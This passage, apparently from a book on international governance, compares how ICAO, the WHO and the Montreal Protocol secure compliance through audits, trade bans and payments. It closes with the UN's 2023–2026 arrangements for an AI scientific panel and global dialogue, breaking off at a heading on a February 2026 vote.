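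Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in "Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?" (2024) that an airline passenger's risk of being killed fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines, navigation and training account for much of the fall, and no one has cleanly separated their effect from that of ICAO's rules. But many of those improvements spread between countries as ICAO standards.

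### The ruling on Flight MH17

ICAO sets safety standards, and its Council also decides disputes between members about the Chicago Convention, though it had little practice in this role until recently.

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. Dutch-led investigators concluded that the launcher came from a Russian military unit. A year later Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution to create an international criminal tribunal. In 2022 the Netherlands and Australia took the case to ICAO, where Russia had no veto and could not vote in its own dispute. They relied on Article 3 bis, which forbids states to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. ICAO's members had added it after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983.

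Russia withdrew from the proceedings in 2024. On 12 May 2025 the Council found the claims "well founded in fact and in law", according to ICAO. This was the first time ICAO had ruled on the merits of a dispute between states. The Dutch foreign minister welcomed the decision, above all for the victims' families (Government of the Netherlands, *ICAO Council*, 2025). On 30 June the Council called on Russia to negotiate reparations with the two countries.

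Instead, Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice that September. Under Article 86, an appeal suspends such a ruling until the court decides. Russia filed its written case on 29 June 2026, and its foreign ministry argued that the Council's members are representatives of governments, not independent judges (TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*). That is true of the Council, but the appeal puts the case before independent judges. The case was still pending in November, when Russia said it would use the proceedings to expose the investigators' bias (Prime's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026)).

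If Russia loses and refuses to comply, Article 88 requires ICAO's Assembly to suspend Russia's vote. This would have little effect on Russia, since the other members already declined to re-elect it to the Council in 2022 and 2025. The Convention's harsher penalty, a ban from other members' airspace, applies only when an airline has defied a ruling.

### The duty to report an outbreak

The WHO's present rules are a response to the cover-up of SARS, a new disease that appeared in southern China in late 2002. Officials there concealed its extent for months while it spread to other countries. Members then rewrote the International Health Regulations, which had covered only a few diseases such as cholera and plague. Since 2007 governments have had to report any event that may become an international health emergency. The WHO can also act on news reports and other unofficial sources and ask a government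 to confirm them, and the government must give a first answer within 24 hours.

The Director-General decides whether to declare an emergency. A committee of experts advises him but cannot overrule him. In July 2022 Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one over mpox although most of his committee had opposed it. This is unusual discretion for one official, but it gives him little power over governments, because a declaration leads only to recommendations. States can, and often do, close their borders against the WHO's advice.

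Verification is much weaker in health than in aviation. Governments grade their own readiness each year, and outside experts evaluate a country only if it invites them. The WHO has no right to enter a hospital or laboratory. The Regulations set no penalty for violations, and a dispute between two states goes to arbitration only if both agree.

### China's first weeks

By the end of December 2019, doctors in Wuhan had seen a cluster of patients with unexplained pneumonia. On 31 December the WHO's office in China picked up a public notice by the city's health authorities. The WHO asked the national government for information the next day and received it on 3 January. That day, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat. Chinese laboratories had sequenced most or all of the virus's genome by then, but the sequence was not made public until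 11 January, when a team in Shanghai published it without official permission. Chinese officials did not publicly confirm that the disease was spreading between people until 20 January.

This sequence does not settle whether China broke the letter of the Regulations, because the 24 hours begin only after a government has assessed the event, so slow assessment can delay the duty to report. China's later refusals are clearer. It did not give a WHO mission in early 2021 the raw records of the first known patients, and that July it rejected a second study that would have audited laboratories in Wuhan.

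The WHO praised China's openness in public, but recordings later obtained by the Associated Press showed its officials complaining in private that China was sharing too little information. Flattery may have seemed the only way to keep information coming, and it hid the problem from other governments, which might otherwise have prepared sooner. Tedros declared an emergency on 30 January 2020. An independent panel led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf concluded in 2021 that he could have done so at least a week earlier. The panel called February a lost month, in which many governments waited to see what would happen despite the declaration.

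### Why honesty costs a government so much

In November 2021 scientists in South Africa and Botswana quickly reported Omicron, a new variant of the COVID-19 virus. Within days dozens of governments restricted flights from southern Africa, against the WHO's advice. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that other countries were punishing it for its skill in genetic sequencing.

Suppose reporting an outbreak costs a country 10 in lost trade and travel. If the country hides the outbreak, other countries find out with probability *p*, and it then loses the same 10 plus a penalty *D*. Reporting costs less on average if 10 is less than *p*(10 + *D*). With no penalty, hiding the outbreak costs less unless discovery is certain. With a penalty of 10, reporting costs less if *p* is above one half. Governments could get the same result without a penalty by limiting their travel bans against countries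 that report outbreaks, so that reporting cost only 5.

The example leaves out that an outbreak may do less damage at home if the country reports it early and gets help. Most governments do report most outbreaks. The temptation not to report is greatest in the first days, when officials can still hope that the disease will die out by itself.

A country therefore loses market access when its airline regulator breaks ICAO's standards, but may lose it when its health ministry follows the WHO's.

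### New health rules and an unfinished treaty

The United States began the latest revision of the Regulations in January 2022 with a long list of proposals. Other governments submitted more than 300 amendments. In June 2024 the Assembly adopted a much shorter set by consensus, which created a new top level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee of the parties to help countries carry out the rules. American and European officials had wanted the committee to press harder on compliance, but African governments preferred a more cooperative one. The revised Regulations still do not provide for inspectors or penalties.

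Eleven of the 197 parties rejected the amendments. Seven, including Germany and Canada, said they needed their parliaments' approval first, and they are likely to join later. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States objected to the content, mainly on grounds of sovereignty. New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025) reports that the United States sent its rejection on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. The opt-out rule therefore bound most countries quickly, but it also let the United States, which had started the revision, stay out.

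The Pandemic Agreement of May 2025 deals with the exchange of pathogen samples for vaccines, which the Regulations mostly leave alone. Scientists need samples and genetic sequences of new pathogens to make vaccines. The countries where diseases emerge are often poor, and during COVID-19 they waited behind rich ones for doses. Indonesia had already used its samples as leverage in 2007, when it stopped sharing bird flu viruses because it expected to be unable to afford the vaccines companies made from them. In 2011 the WHO's members settled that dispute with a framework under which manufacturers sign contracts to supply the WHO in a pandemic, but it covers only influenza.

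The new agreement would extend the idea to other pathogens with pandemic potential. Manufacturers in the scheme would make 20 per cent of their production available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. But the negotiators left the working details to an annex, and states can't sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). The Assembly missed its first deadline for the annex, in May 2026, and gave the negotiators another year.

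*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes rival designs from the African Group and the EU. Both include binding contracts and a network of laboratories that the WHO would coordinate. They differ over where samples and data should be held, on what terms laboratories may pass them on, and when a company's duty to share its products begins. Developed countries also want users to be able to download genetic sequences anonymously (Hindustan Times, *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*), but then nobody would know which company owes what. Companies can now design a vaccine from a sequence alone, so a rule that covered only physical samples would be easy to avoid. Supporters of open access answer that requiring users to register could slow research when days matter.

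Almost every regional bloc called for contracts with drug companies when talks resumed in September (Cullinan's *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (2026)). The ninth round ended on 13 November with progress on both access and benefits but no agreement. Negotiators will meet again in January, February and March (Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026)), and the new target is the Assembly of May 2027. In October, 153 countries supported a UN declaration on pandemics that does not settle the dispute over the annex, while the United States, Israel and Argentina opposed it (Arete News' *U.N. adopts pandemic declaration as global health divisions deepen* (2026)).

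### The American withdrawal

President Trump gave the WHO a year's notice on his first day back in office, in January 2025. He blamed its handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and its lack of independence from its members. The Independent's *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization* notes that the agency made costly mistakes, such as advising the public against masks at one point, and that it did not officially reverse, until 2024, its claim that the virus wasn't airborne. The US considers its withdrawal to have taken effect on 22 January 2026.

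The WHO's constitution has no clause on leaving. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave if it gave a year's notice and paid what it owed for that year. It has not paid its dues for 2024 or 2025, which total about 260 million dollars. The State Department denies that American law makes payment a condition of leaving. Lawrence Gostin, a health law scholar at Georgetown University, calls the exit a clear violation of that law but expects Trump to get away with it, according to Prothom Alo's *US withdraws from the World Health Organization*. Diplomats told AFP before the Assembly in May 2026 that they preferred a "grey zone" about whether the United States was still a member (The Standard's *WHO kicks off annual assembly amid hantavirus, Ebola crises* (2026)).

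The United States had supplied about 18 per cent of the WHO's money, mostly in voluntary contributions. The agency cut its management team in half and removed 1,241 posts. Tedros has asked members to raise their fees until they cover half of the budget, so that the WHO is "no longer a contractor to the biggest donors" (Free Malaysia Today's *WHO chief says turmoil creates chance for reset* (2026)). American officials admit they have not yet replaced the outbreak data they used to get through the WHO.

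The withdrawal was an odd check on power, since China had withheld the information and remained a full member, while the WHO, which had failed to get it, lost nearly a fifth of its funding. The same American government won re-election to the ICAO Council eight months after giving notice that it would leave the WHO. American airlines need landing rights and common standards every day, but the benefits of outbreak data are easy to overlook between epidemics.

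### Smallpox

The WHO also ran one of the most successful international programmes in history, the campaign against smallpox. In 1967 the disease still infected perhaps 10 to 15 million people a year and killed about two million. The Soviet Union had proposed a worldwide campaign in 1958, but the effort got little money until the Assembly narrowly approved a larger budget in 1966. An American doctor, Donald Henderson, led the expanded programme, and the Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine.

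Teams first tried to vaccinate whole populations against smallpox. They did better by searching for cases, isolating the patients and vaccinating everyone around them, which could stop the disease even where many people remained unprotected. Governments sometimes hid outbreaks. Iran concealed one in 1970, and the disease spread through Iraq to Yugoslavia, where 35 people died in 1972. The campaign responded by rewarding reports. Searchers in India paid people who led them to a case, and in 1978 the WHO offered 1,000 dollars to anyone who reported a confirmed case. The last natural infection was in Somalia in October 1977, and international commissions checked country after country before the Assembly declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

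The campaign cost about 300 million dollars over its final decade or so, and rich countries soon saved more than they had paid because they no longer had to vaccinate their own people. Smallpox was also unusually easy to eradicate. It had no animal host, most patients had a visible rash, and one dose of a cheap vaccine protected people for years. The WHO's work was still impressive, but no later campaign has had all of these advantages. Polio, which the WHO set out to eradicate in 1988, still circulates.

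Two known stocks of the smallpox virus remain, in Atlanta and in Siberia, and the World Health Assembly has put off their destruction since the 1990s. WHO teams inspect both laboratories. The Atlanta inspections now depend on the consent of the United States, which has left the WHO.

### Better design or easier interests?

Airlines want common rules because a pilot who flies to many countries can't learn a different set of signals for each, and because a crash in one country frightens passengers in others. Perhaps aviation rules succeed simply because nearly everybody gains from following them.

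ICAO's work on climate change supports this view. From 2012 the EU required foreign airlines to hold emissions permits for flights to and from Europe, and used access to its market to enforce the rule. China forbade its airlines to take part without permission, and the US Congress passed a law that allowed the government to keep American airlines out. Before the end of the year the EU suspended the rule for flights to and from other continents. ICAO's members agreed on a weaker scheme in 2016, in which airlines buy credits to offset part of their emissions. Participation was voluntary until 2027, and China and India stayed out. ICAO had the same lawmaking procedure as for safety, and the market was just as valuable, but the largest aviation powers didn't want the rule.

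Interests don't fully explain compliance, however. Thailand had as much reason to want safe airlines in 2005 as in 2015, and the standards were already in place. Its government rebuilt its aviation regulator only after auditors published their findings and other countries began to restrict Thai airlines. Where governments broadly accept a standard but some neglect it, audits and the threat of lost access can make a large difference. They have had much less effect where a powerful state rejects the rule itself.

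Aviation's penalty would be hard to copy in health, because closing borders to a country that hid an outbreak would look much like the travel bans that tempt governments to hide outbreaks. Paying countries to report early avoids this problem, but the money has to come quickly. In 2017 the World Bank created a fund, partly financed by bonds, to send money to poor countries in a pandemic. Its rules allowed payment only after about twelve weeks had passed since the start of an outbreak, a minimum number of people had died, and the disease had spread to several countries. The fund released its 196 million dollars for COVID-19 in April 2020, far too late to reward early reporting.

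## The Montreal Protocol: how trade penalties and payments made cooperation hold

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and every country in the UN has joined it. It uses both payments and the loss of market access to keep countries cooperating. By contrast, the World Bank's pandemic fund paid too late to reward anyone, and ICAO's members never threatened to close their airports over carbon emissions.

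### Chlorine in the stratosphere

Ozone is a form of oxygen that absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation high above the ground. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap gases that don't burn or poison people, and manufacturers used them for decades in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Almost nothing breaks them down at ground level, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. Each atom can then destroy ozone in two steps:

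Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reaction leaves the chlorine unchanged, so each atom can destroy up to about 100,000 ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described this danger in 1974. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 called for research and monitoring but required no cuts, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) recounts. Two months later, British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before researchers had proved that CFCs caused the hole.

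CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere, so a country that gives them up pays the full cost but shares the benefit with everyone. That gives each government a reason to wait for others to act first.

### The bargain of 1987

The treaty limits what each party produces and consumes. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, with each chemical weighted by how much ozone it destroys. Governments could calculate consumption from factory and customs records, without measuring leaks from millions of refrigerators.

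Richer countries agreed to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to four-fifths and finally to half of that level. The original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* made the last cut automatic unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise, so governments that wanted to relax the schedule had to win the vote. The snapback clause in the Iran nuclear deal later put a similar burden on governments that wanted to keep sanctions lifted.

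Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg per person a year could wait ten years before making the same cuts, and could increase their use in the meantime.

Parties also had to stop importing the chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop exporting to them. The import ban extended to products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A country that never signed could avoid these bans by showing that it met the treaty's limits, so the bans penalized countries for failing to cut the chemicals.

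Panels of experts review the science, the substitutes and the costs at least every four years. Many of the engineers on these panels come from companies that use or sell the chemicals, so they know which substitutes work but may have a stake in the panels' conclusions. In 2025 Kuwait warned of bias and conflicts of interest in the group that estimates how much money developing countries need, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

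### Tightening the rules without a new treaty

Halving CFC use would not have saved the ozone layer, because chlorine would have kept building up. But the parties had given themselves an unusual power to strengthen the rules by adjusting the schedule for any chemical the treaty already covers. If they fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, though since the early 1990s it has had to include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The decisions normally take effect six months after parties receive notice of them and "shall be binding on all Parties", according to the clause quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

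This makes the meeting of the parties a supranational body within a narrow field. It can bind a state to a cut that the state voted against and its parliament never saw. The state can't opt out, as it could with a new ICAO standard. It can avoid the cut only by leaving the whole treaty on a year's notice and facing the trade bans.

At their 1990 meeting in London, the parties used both the fast route, adjustment, and the ordinary one, amendment. They adjusted the schedule to phase out CFCs by 2000 instead of cutting them by half. They agreed on this adjustment on 29 June 1990, and it entered into force on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). They also added new chemicals to the treaty through an amendment, which needed ratification. It entered into force in August 1992 and at first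 bound only the countries that had ratified it. Later adjustments brought the CFC deadline for rich countries forward to 1996, and in 2007 the parties moved up the phase-out of HCFCs, the first replacements for CFCs, by a decade.

No majority has ever outvoted a minority under the treaty. In July 2026 a dispute over a committee seat nearly led to a vote, which Earth Negotiations Bulletin says would have been the first in the protocol's history, but the parties settled it by acclamation. Governments that know they can be outvoted may compromise sooner, though nobody can measure how often that has happened. Powerful members have also obtained exceptions. When the deadline for phasing out the pesticide methyl bromide arrived in 2005, the United States secured large exemptions for its strawberry and tomato growers.

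### What the trade ban does to the payoffs

In the earlier example of two rivals, each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Now suppose that holding back means joining a treaty, and that a state outside the treaty loses 2 in trade if the other state has joined.

| | B joins | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A joins** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
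| **A stays out** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B joins, A gets 3 by joining and only 2 by staying out. If B stays out, A gets 0 by joining and 1 by staying out, since there is no member to cut off its trade. Each state therefore does best to copy the other. It is stable for both to join, but also for neither to join, so if a government doubts that the other will join, it will stay out too.

A minimum-participation clause removes most of that risk because the treaty binds nobody until enough states have ratified it. If both states must ratify, one that ratifies alone still gets 1 instead of 0. Ratifying is then never worse than waiting, and it is much better if the other state ratifies too.

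The economist Scott Barrett made this mechanism central to his theory of self-enforcing treaties, which states keep without any authority above them. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) he applied the theory to Montreal and stressed that trade bans work through a tipping point. Suppose there are many equal states, that joining costs each of them 1, and that an outsider loses 0.25 in trade for every member. A state gains by joining only if more than four others are already in. With three members, each would rather leave, and the treaty collapses. With six, each member would lose 1.25 by leaving and save only 1, and everyone outside wants to join. If the treaty takes effect only once six states have ratified it, they pass the tipping point together.

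To take effect, the protocol needed at least 11 ratifications from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals. In practice, both the United States and most of western Europe had to ratify it. The treaty took effect on schedule, on 1 January 1989.

The threat of a trade ban only works if members would carry it out, and such bans usually hurt both sides. Barrett argues that members had a reason to apply this one because it protected their own industries. Free trade would have let CFC factories outside the treaty expand to serve customers inside it. *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett 2009) counts these credible sanctions among the main causes of the treaty's success. South Korea, a large exporter of refrigerators and electronics, joined in 1992. Members rarely needed to use the bans because almost every country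 soon joined.

### Paying for the poor countries' share

Trade bans alone would not have persuaded China and India to join, which had huge home markets and expected hundreds of millions of families to buy their first refrigerator. Suppose such a country gets a payoff of 1 if all countries cut back, because it can't easily afford the substitutes, and 4 if it alone carries on. A trade loss of 2 cuts the 4 to 2, which is still better than 1. A payment of 1.5 raises the payoff from joining to 2.5, which is more than the 2 from staying out, so the country joins.

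In London in 1990 the richer parties created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching, for example when a factory has to replace its machines. The first budget was 160 million dollars for three years, with another 80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Donors largely control the World Bank, but they share control of the Multilateral Fund with developing countries. The fund's executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries, and if they have to vote, a decision needs a majority of each group. Donors can still decide every three years how much to put in.

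### When a party falls behind

Since 1992 a party that misses a target has had to explain itself to an Implementation Committee of ten other parties. A government can also report its own failure, and many do, because the usual response is a timetable and help in meeting it. If that fails, the full meeting of the parties can issue a warning or suspend trade rights under the treaty.

Russia's case shows how trade penalties and payments can work together. In 1995 Russia admitted that it could not stop making CFCs by the 1996 deadline. The parties restricted its CFC exports, and foreign donors paid to close its factories, which stopped production at the end of 2000. The parties did not suspend a member's trade in a controlled chemical until November 2025, when they stopped all legal trade in HCFCs with North Korea. Sanctions had already cut North Korea off from most trade, so its case is weak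 evidence of how a larger economy would react.

### The hidden CFC-11

The treaty has no inspectors, and governments report their own production and trade. But scientists can check the reported totals by measuring the gases in the atmosphere. Suppose the atmosphere holds 5,000 kilotonnes of a gas and 2 per cent of it breaks down each year. Without new emissions, the total would fall by 100 kilotonnes in a year. If it falls by only 60, emissions were 40 kilotonnes. Some of that may have leaked from old refrigerators and foam, so researchers have to estimate those leaks before they can suspect new production.

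In 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the American ocean and atmosphere agency NOAA, and colleagues reported in *Nature* that CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, was disappearing from the air much more slowly than it should have, even though parties had reported almost no production for years. The gap in concentrations between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, which pointed to a new source in the north. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found foam makers in China who said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

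In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China, mainly to Shandong and Hebei provinces. Stations on a South Korean and a Japanese island record spikes in the gas when the wind blows from the mainland. The team combined these readings with weather models to find where the air had picked up the gas. The Chinese government disputed the scale of the problem but inspected foam makers and closed illegal plants. In 2021, the same research groups reported that global emissions had dropped sharply by 2019 and that eastern China accounted for much of the fall.

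No other country imposed a trade ban, and the parties never formally found China in breach. Publicity and police work inside China seem to have been enough, perhaps because the government had little to gain from a few firms selling cheap foam. Expecting the same result would be riskier if a government itself wanted the banned product.

Luck also helped, because the island stations happened to be downwind. Researchers never identified the source of the rest of the increase, and large parts of the world have no station close enough to trace a leak. The monitoring network is now shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's permanent office, reports that the parties discussed new stations in the global South in November 2026 but could not agree on how to run them.

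### Recovery, with gaps

The parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of the chemicals they agreed to eliminate. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) found that atmospheric chlorine and bromine from the long-lived chemicals were still declining. On current policies, the assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, by 2045 over the Arctic and by about 2066 over the Antarctic, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). Without the treaty, CFCs would have destroyed more ozone and, as strong greenhouse gases, caused more warming. One calculation in *Nature*, reported in The New Indian Express' *Climate action whose time is here*, put the warming avoided at about 2.5°C by the end of the century.

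The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence about recovery. The Antarctic hole of 2025 was the fifth smallest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, at about 27 million square kilometres, because the ring of winds that traps cold air over the pole was unusually large. NASA's ozone team estimates that the 2026 hole would have been 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels (The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026)).

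The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up as raw material for other products, on the assumption that very little escapes. This gap in the original rules has become more important. Reimann et al. (2026) estimate that about 3.6 per cent of production leaks, not the 0.5 per cent assumed in earlier projections, and that this could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by seven years. Use of these raw materials rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, according to Refindustry. In 2025 the parties tried and failed to agree on limits (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

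### The Kigali Amendment

Many of the products that replaced CFCs use hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete ozone but trap far more heat than the same weight of carbon dioxide. In October 2016 the parties extended the treaty to HFCs at a meeting in Rwanda. Richer countries are to cut HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036. Most developing countries, including China, have until 2045 to cut them by 80 per cent, and a group that includes India and the Gulf states has until 2047 to cut them by 85 per cent.

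The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) projects that phasing down HFCs will prevent more than 80 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent by 2050 and up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. World production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. Governments had to ratify the change because HFCs were a class of chemical new to the protocol, and 175 of the 198 parties had done so by October 2026. From 2033, those that have ratified must stop trading HFCs with those that have not.

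Funding is tighter than the schedules suggest. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that the treaty's experts estimated developing countries would need between 1.23 and 1.69 billion dollars for 2027 to 2029. In November the parties agreed on 695 million, including 335 million left unspent from earlier years. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that the previous three-year budget was a record 965 million. American and Australian delegates said in July that this had far exceeded what developing countries needed, and the unspent money partly supports their claim. But India's group must freeze its HFC use from 2028, so demand for funding is likely to grow.

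Atmospheric measurements also imply that 9.6 to 13.3 kilotonnes more HFC-23 escape each year than reports account for. HFC-23 is an especially strong greenhouse gas that factories produce as an unwanted by-product of making a common refrigerant, and parties are supposed to destroy it. The treaty counts one tonne of it as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the unaccounted emissions are equivalent to 140 to 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. At their November meeting, the parties encouraged governments to share measurements voluntarily and asked for more analysis.

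### Was ozone an easy case?

Sceptics can argue that the treaty worked because the problem was unusually easy. A few companies made nearly all the CFCs, and the American firm DuPont alone made about a quarter. A few large producers are much easier to regulate than millions of users. DuPont publicly supported international limits in 1986, when it already faced rules at home and expected to sell the substitutes.

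The United States also stood to gain far more from the treaty than it would spend. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein relies on official estimates from the time, which put the treaty's benefits to the country at about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided skin cancer, and its costs at $21 billion. Even acting alone, the United States would have gained well over $1 trillion. By these estimates, restraint was its better choice whatever other countries did, so the most powerful state did not face a prisoner's dilemma.

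James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the cuts countries made in the late 1980s went further than the treaty then required and looked like what they would have done voluntarily. This is good evidence about those years, though companies may have cut early because they expected stricter rules. It is weaker evidence about later years, because the hardest cuts came after 1990, in countries with less money and less fear of skin cancer. Countries such as India and China did face the dilemma, and trade bans and payments changed it.

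Substitutes became available partly because of the treaty. In 1987 there was no proven replacement for many uses, including as solvents for cleaning circuit boards. Once governments set a date for ending the supply, companies invested in alternatives, and electronics makers found that they could often clean with water or skip the cleaning. Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who led the UN's environment programme during the negotiations, called this approach "start and strengthen". It works only if industry can replace the technology at a reasonable price, which governments can't know in advance.

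### Kyoto without the penalties

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was an attempt to repeat Montreal for greenhouse gases. Industrialised countries promised to cut their emissions by about 5 per cent on average from 1990 levels by 2008–2012. Developing countries had no targets, and the treaty set no date for introducing them. It had a minimum-participation clause, which Russia's ratification satisfied in 2004, but no trade penalty for countries that stayed out. In the table, a state that stays out of such a treaty gets 4 once the others are bound.

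The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. Sunstein uses estimates that the agreement would cost the country 325 billion dollars and bring it 12 billion in direct benefits, almost the reverse of the balance under the Montreal Protocol. Daniel Magraw replied that the comparison plays down the differences between the two problems and that such calculations are not reliable enough to depend on. Long-term climate damage is much harder to price than a replacement gas, but the estimates still help explain how American politicians saw the deal.

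Kyoto's penalty for missing a target was weak as well. A country had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 per cent. But each country had to agree to its own next target, so it could ask for an easier one or leave the treaty. Canada, whose emissions had risen well above its target, announced its withdrawal in December 2011 and faced no penalty. The countries that stayed in met their targets overall, but global emissions kept rising. The collapse of Soviet industry after 1990 and the recession of 2008 had helped those countries meet their targets.

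Adding Montreal's trade bans to a climate treaty would be complicated because nearly every product involves carbon emissions. A ban would either cover most of world trade or require measuring the emissions behind each item. In a 2008 article, Barrett doubted that governments would carry out such a sweeping threat or that others would accept it as legitimate. He proposed separate agreements for particular gases and industries, each with penalties that suit it. He has since used an experimental game to test the 2015 Paris Agreement, under which countries set their own targets. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* (2021) reports his finding that the agreement's approach gives players no assurance that others will do their part.

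The Kigali Amendment comes closest to what Barrett proposed, because it put one family of greenhouse gases under a treaty that already had a fund and trade penalties. The US Senate, which would never have approved Kyoto, approved it in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, with support from American chemical companies that wanted to keep their access to foreign markets. Although the United States is leaving the UN climate convention, its delegates still took part in the ozone talks in July 2026, where they argued about the size of the Multilateral Fund.

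## The United Nations and artificial intelligence, 2023 to 2026

The UN now has a panel of experts on artificial intelligence, but it reports to a yearly meeting that can only discuss its findings. Governments settled on this arrangement after the Secretary-General had suggested a much stronger one. Unlike the AI panel, the Montreal Protocol's experts report to a meeting of governments that can tighten the rules for every party.

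### From an agency to a panel

In June 2023 António Guterres said he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. In July, at the Security Council's first meeting on AI, he also named ICAO and the UN's climate panel as possible models. The three do very different work, from the IAEA's inspections to the climate panel's summaries of research.

In autumn 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed an advisory body of 39 people from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups. For its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the group looked at seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's principles on AI and the declaration from Britain's 2023 summit on AI safety. The seven rich democracies of the G7 had taken part in all of them, while 118 countries, most of them in the global South, had taken part in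 none.

Officials have repeated that number ever since, though it partly reflects how few countries the G7 and the G20 admit, since two of the seven initiatives came from those groups. It also leaves out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, which all 193 member states adopted. Still, most governments had no say in the talks about the most capable models. Many would also have come to them with little prepared, since fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, according to UN trade officials cited by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

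The advisory body proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a fund for poorer countries and several smaller measures, but not an agency. It said governments might need an institution that could monitor and enforce if the risks became more serious. On 22 September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement in which governments promised to create the panel and the dialogue. Negotiators in New York then spent several months on the details, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The Assembly adopted the result, Resolution 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025.

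### What the two bodies may do

The table summarises the two mandates in the resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

| | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years, at most two of any nationality or affiliation | All governments, with companies, researchers and campaign groups |
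| Who chooses | The Secretary-General proposes a list and the Assembly appoints | The Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country |
| Task | Summarise and analyse existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects | Discuss cooperation and share experience |
| Output | One report a year, plus short briefs, without policy prescriptions | A summary by the co-chairs, after a meeting of up to two days a year |

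Both bodies must leave out military uses of AI. Neither can demand documents from a company, inspect a data centre or penalise anyone. UN staff must support them "within existing resources", which are shrinking, though donors can contribute if the UN discloses their gifts.

The Assembly also placed some checks on the panel. Candidates must disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep doing so. UN employees cannot serve. According to Oweke's *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, the Assembly can end both bodies when it reviews the Compact, probably between October 2027 and August 2028. Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, notes that the Assembly could instead use the review to begin talks on a treaty.

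Government delegates approve the summary of each UN climate panel report line by line, while the AI panel had full discretion over its own text. Diplomats therefore can't weaken its findings. But governments find it hard to disown a text they have approved, and no government has formally endorsed the AI panel's conclusions.

### The vote of February 2026

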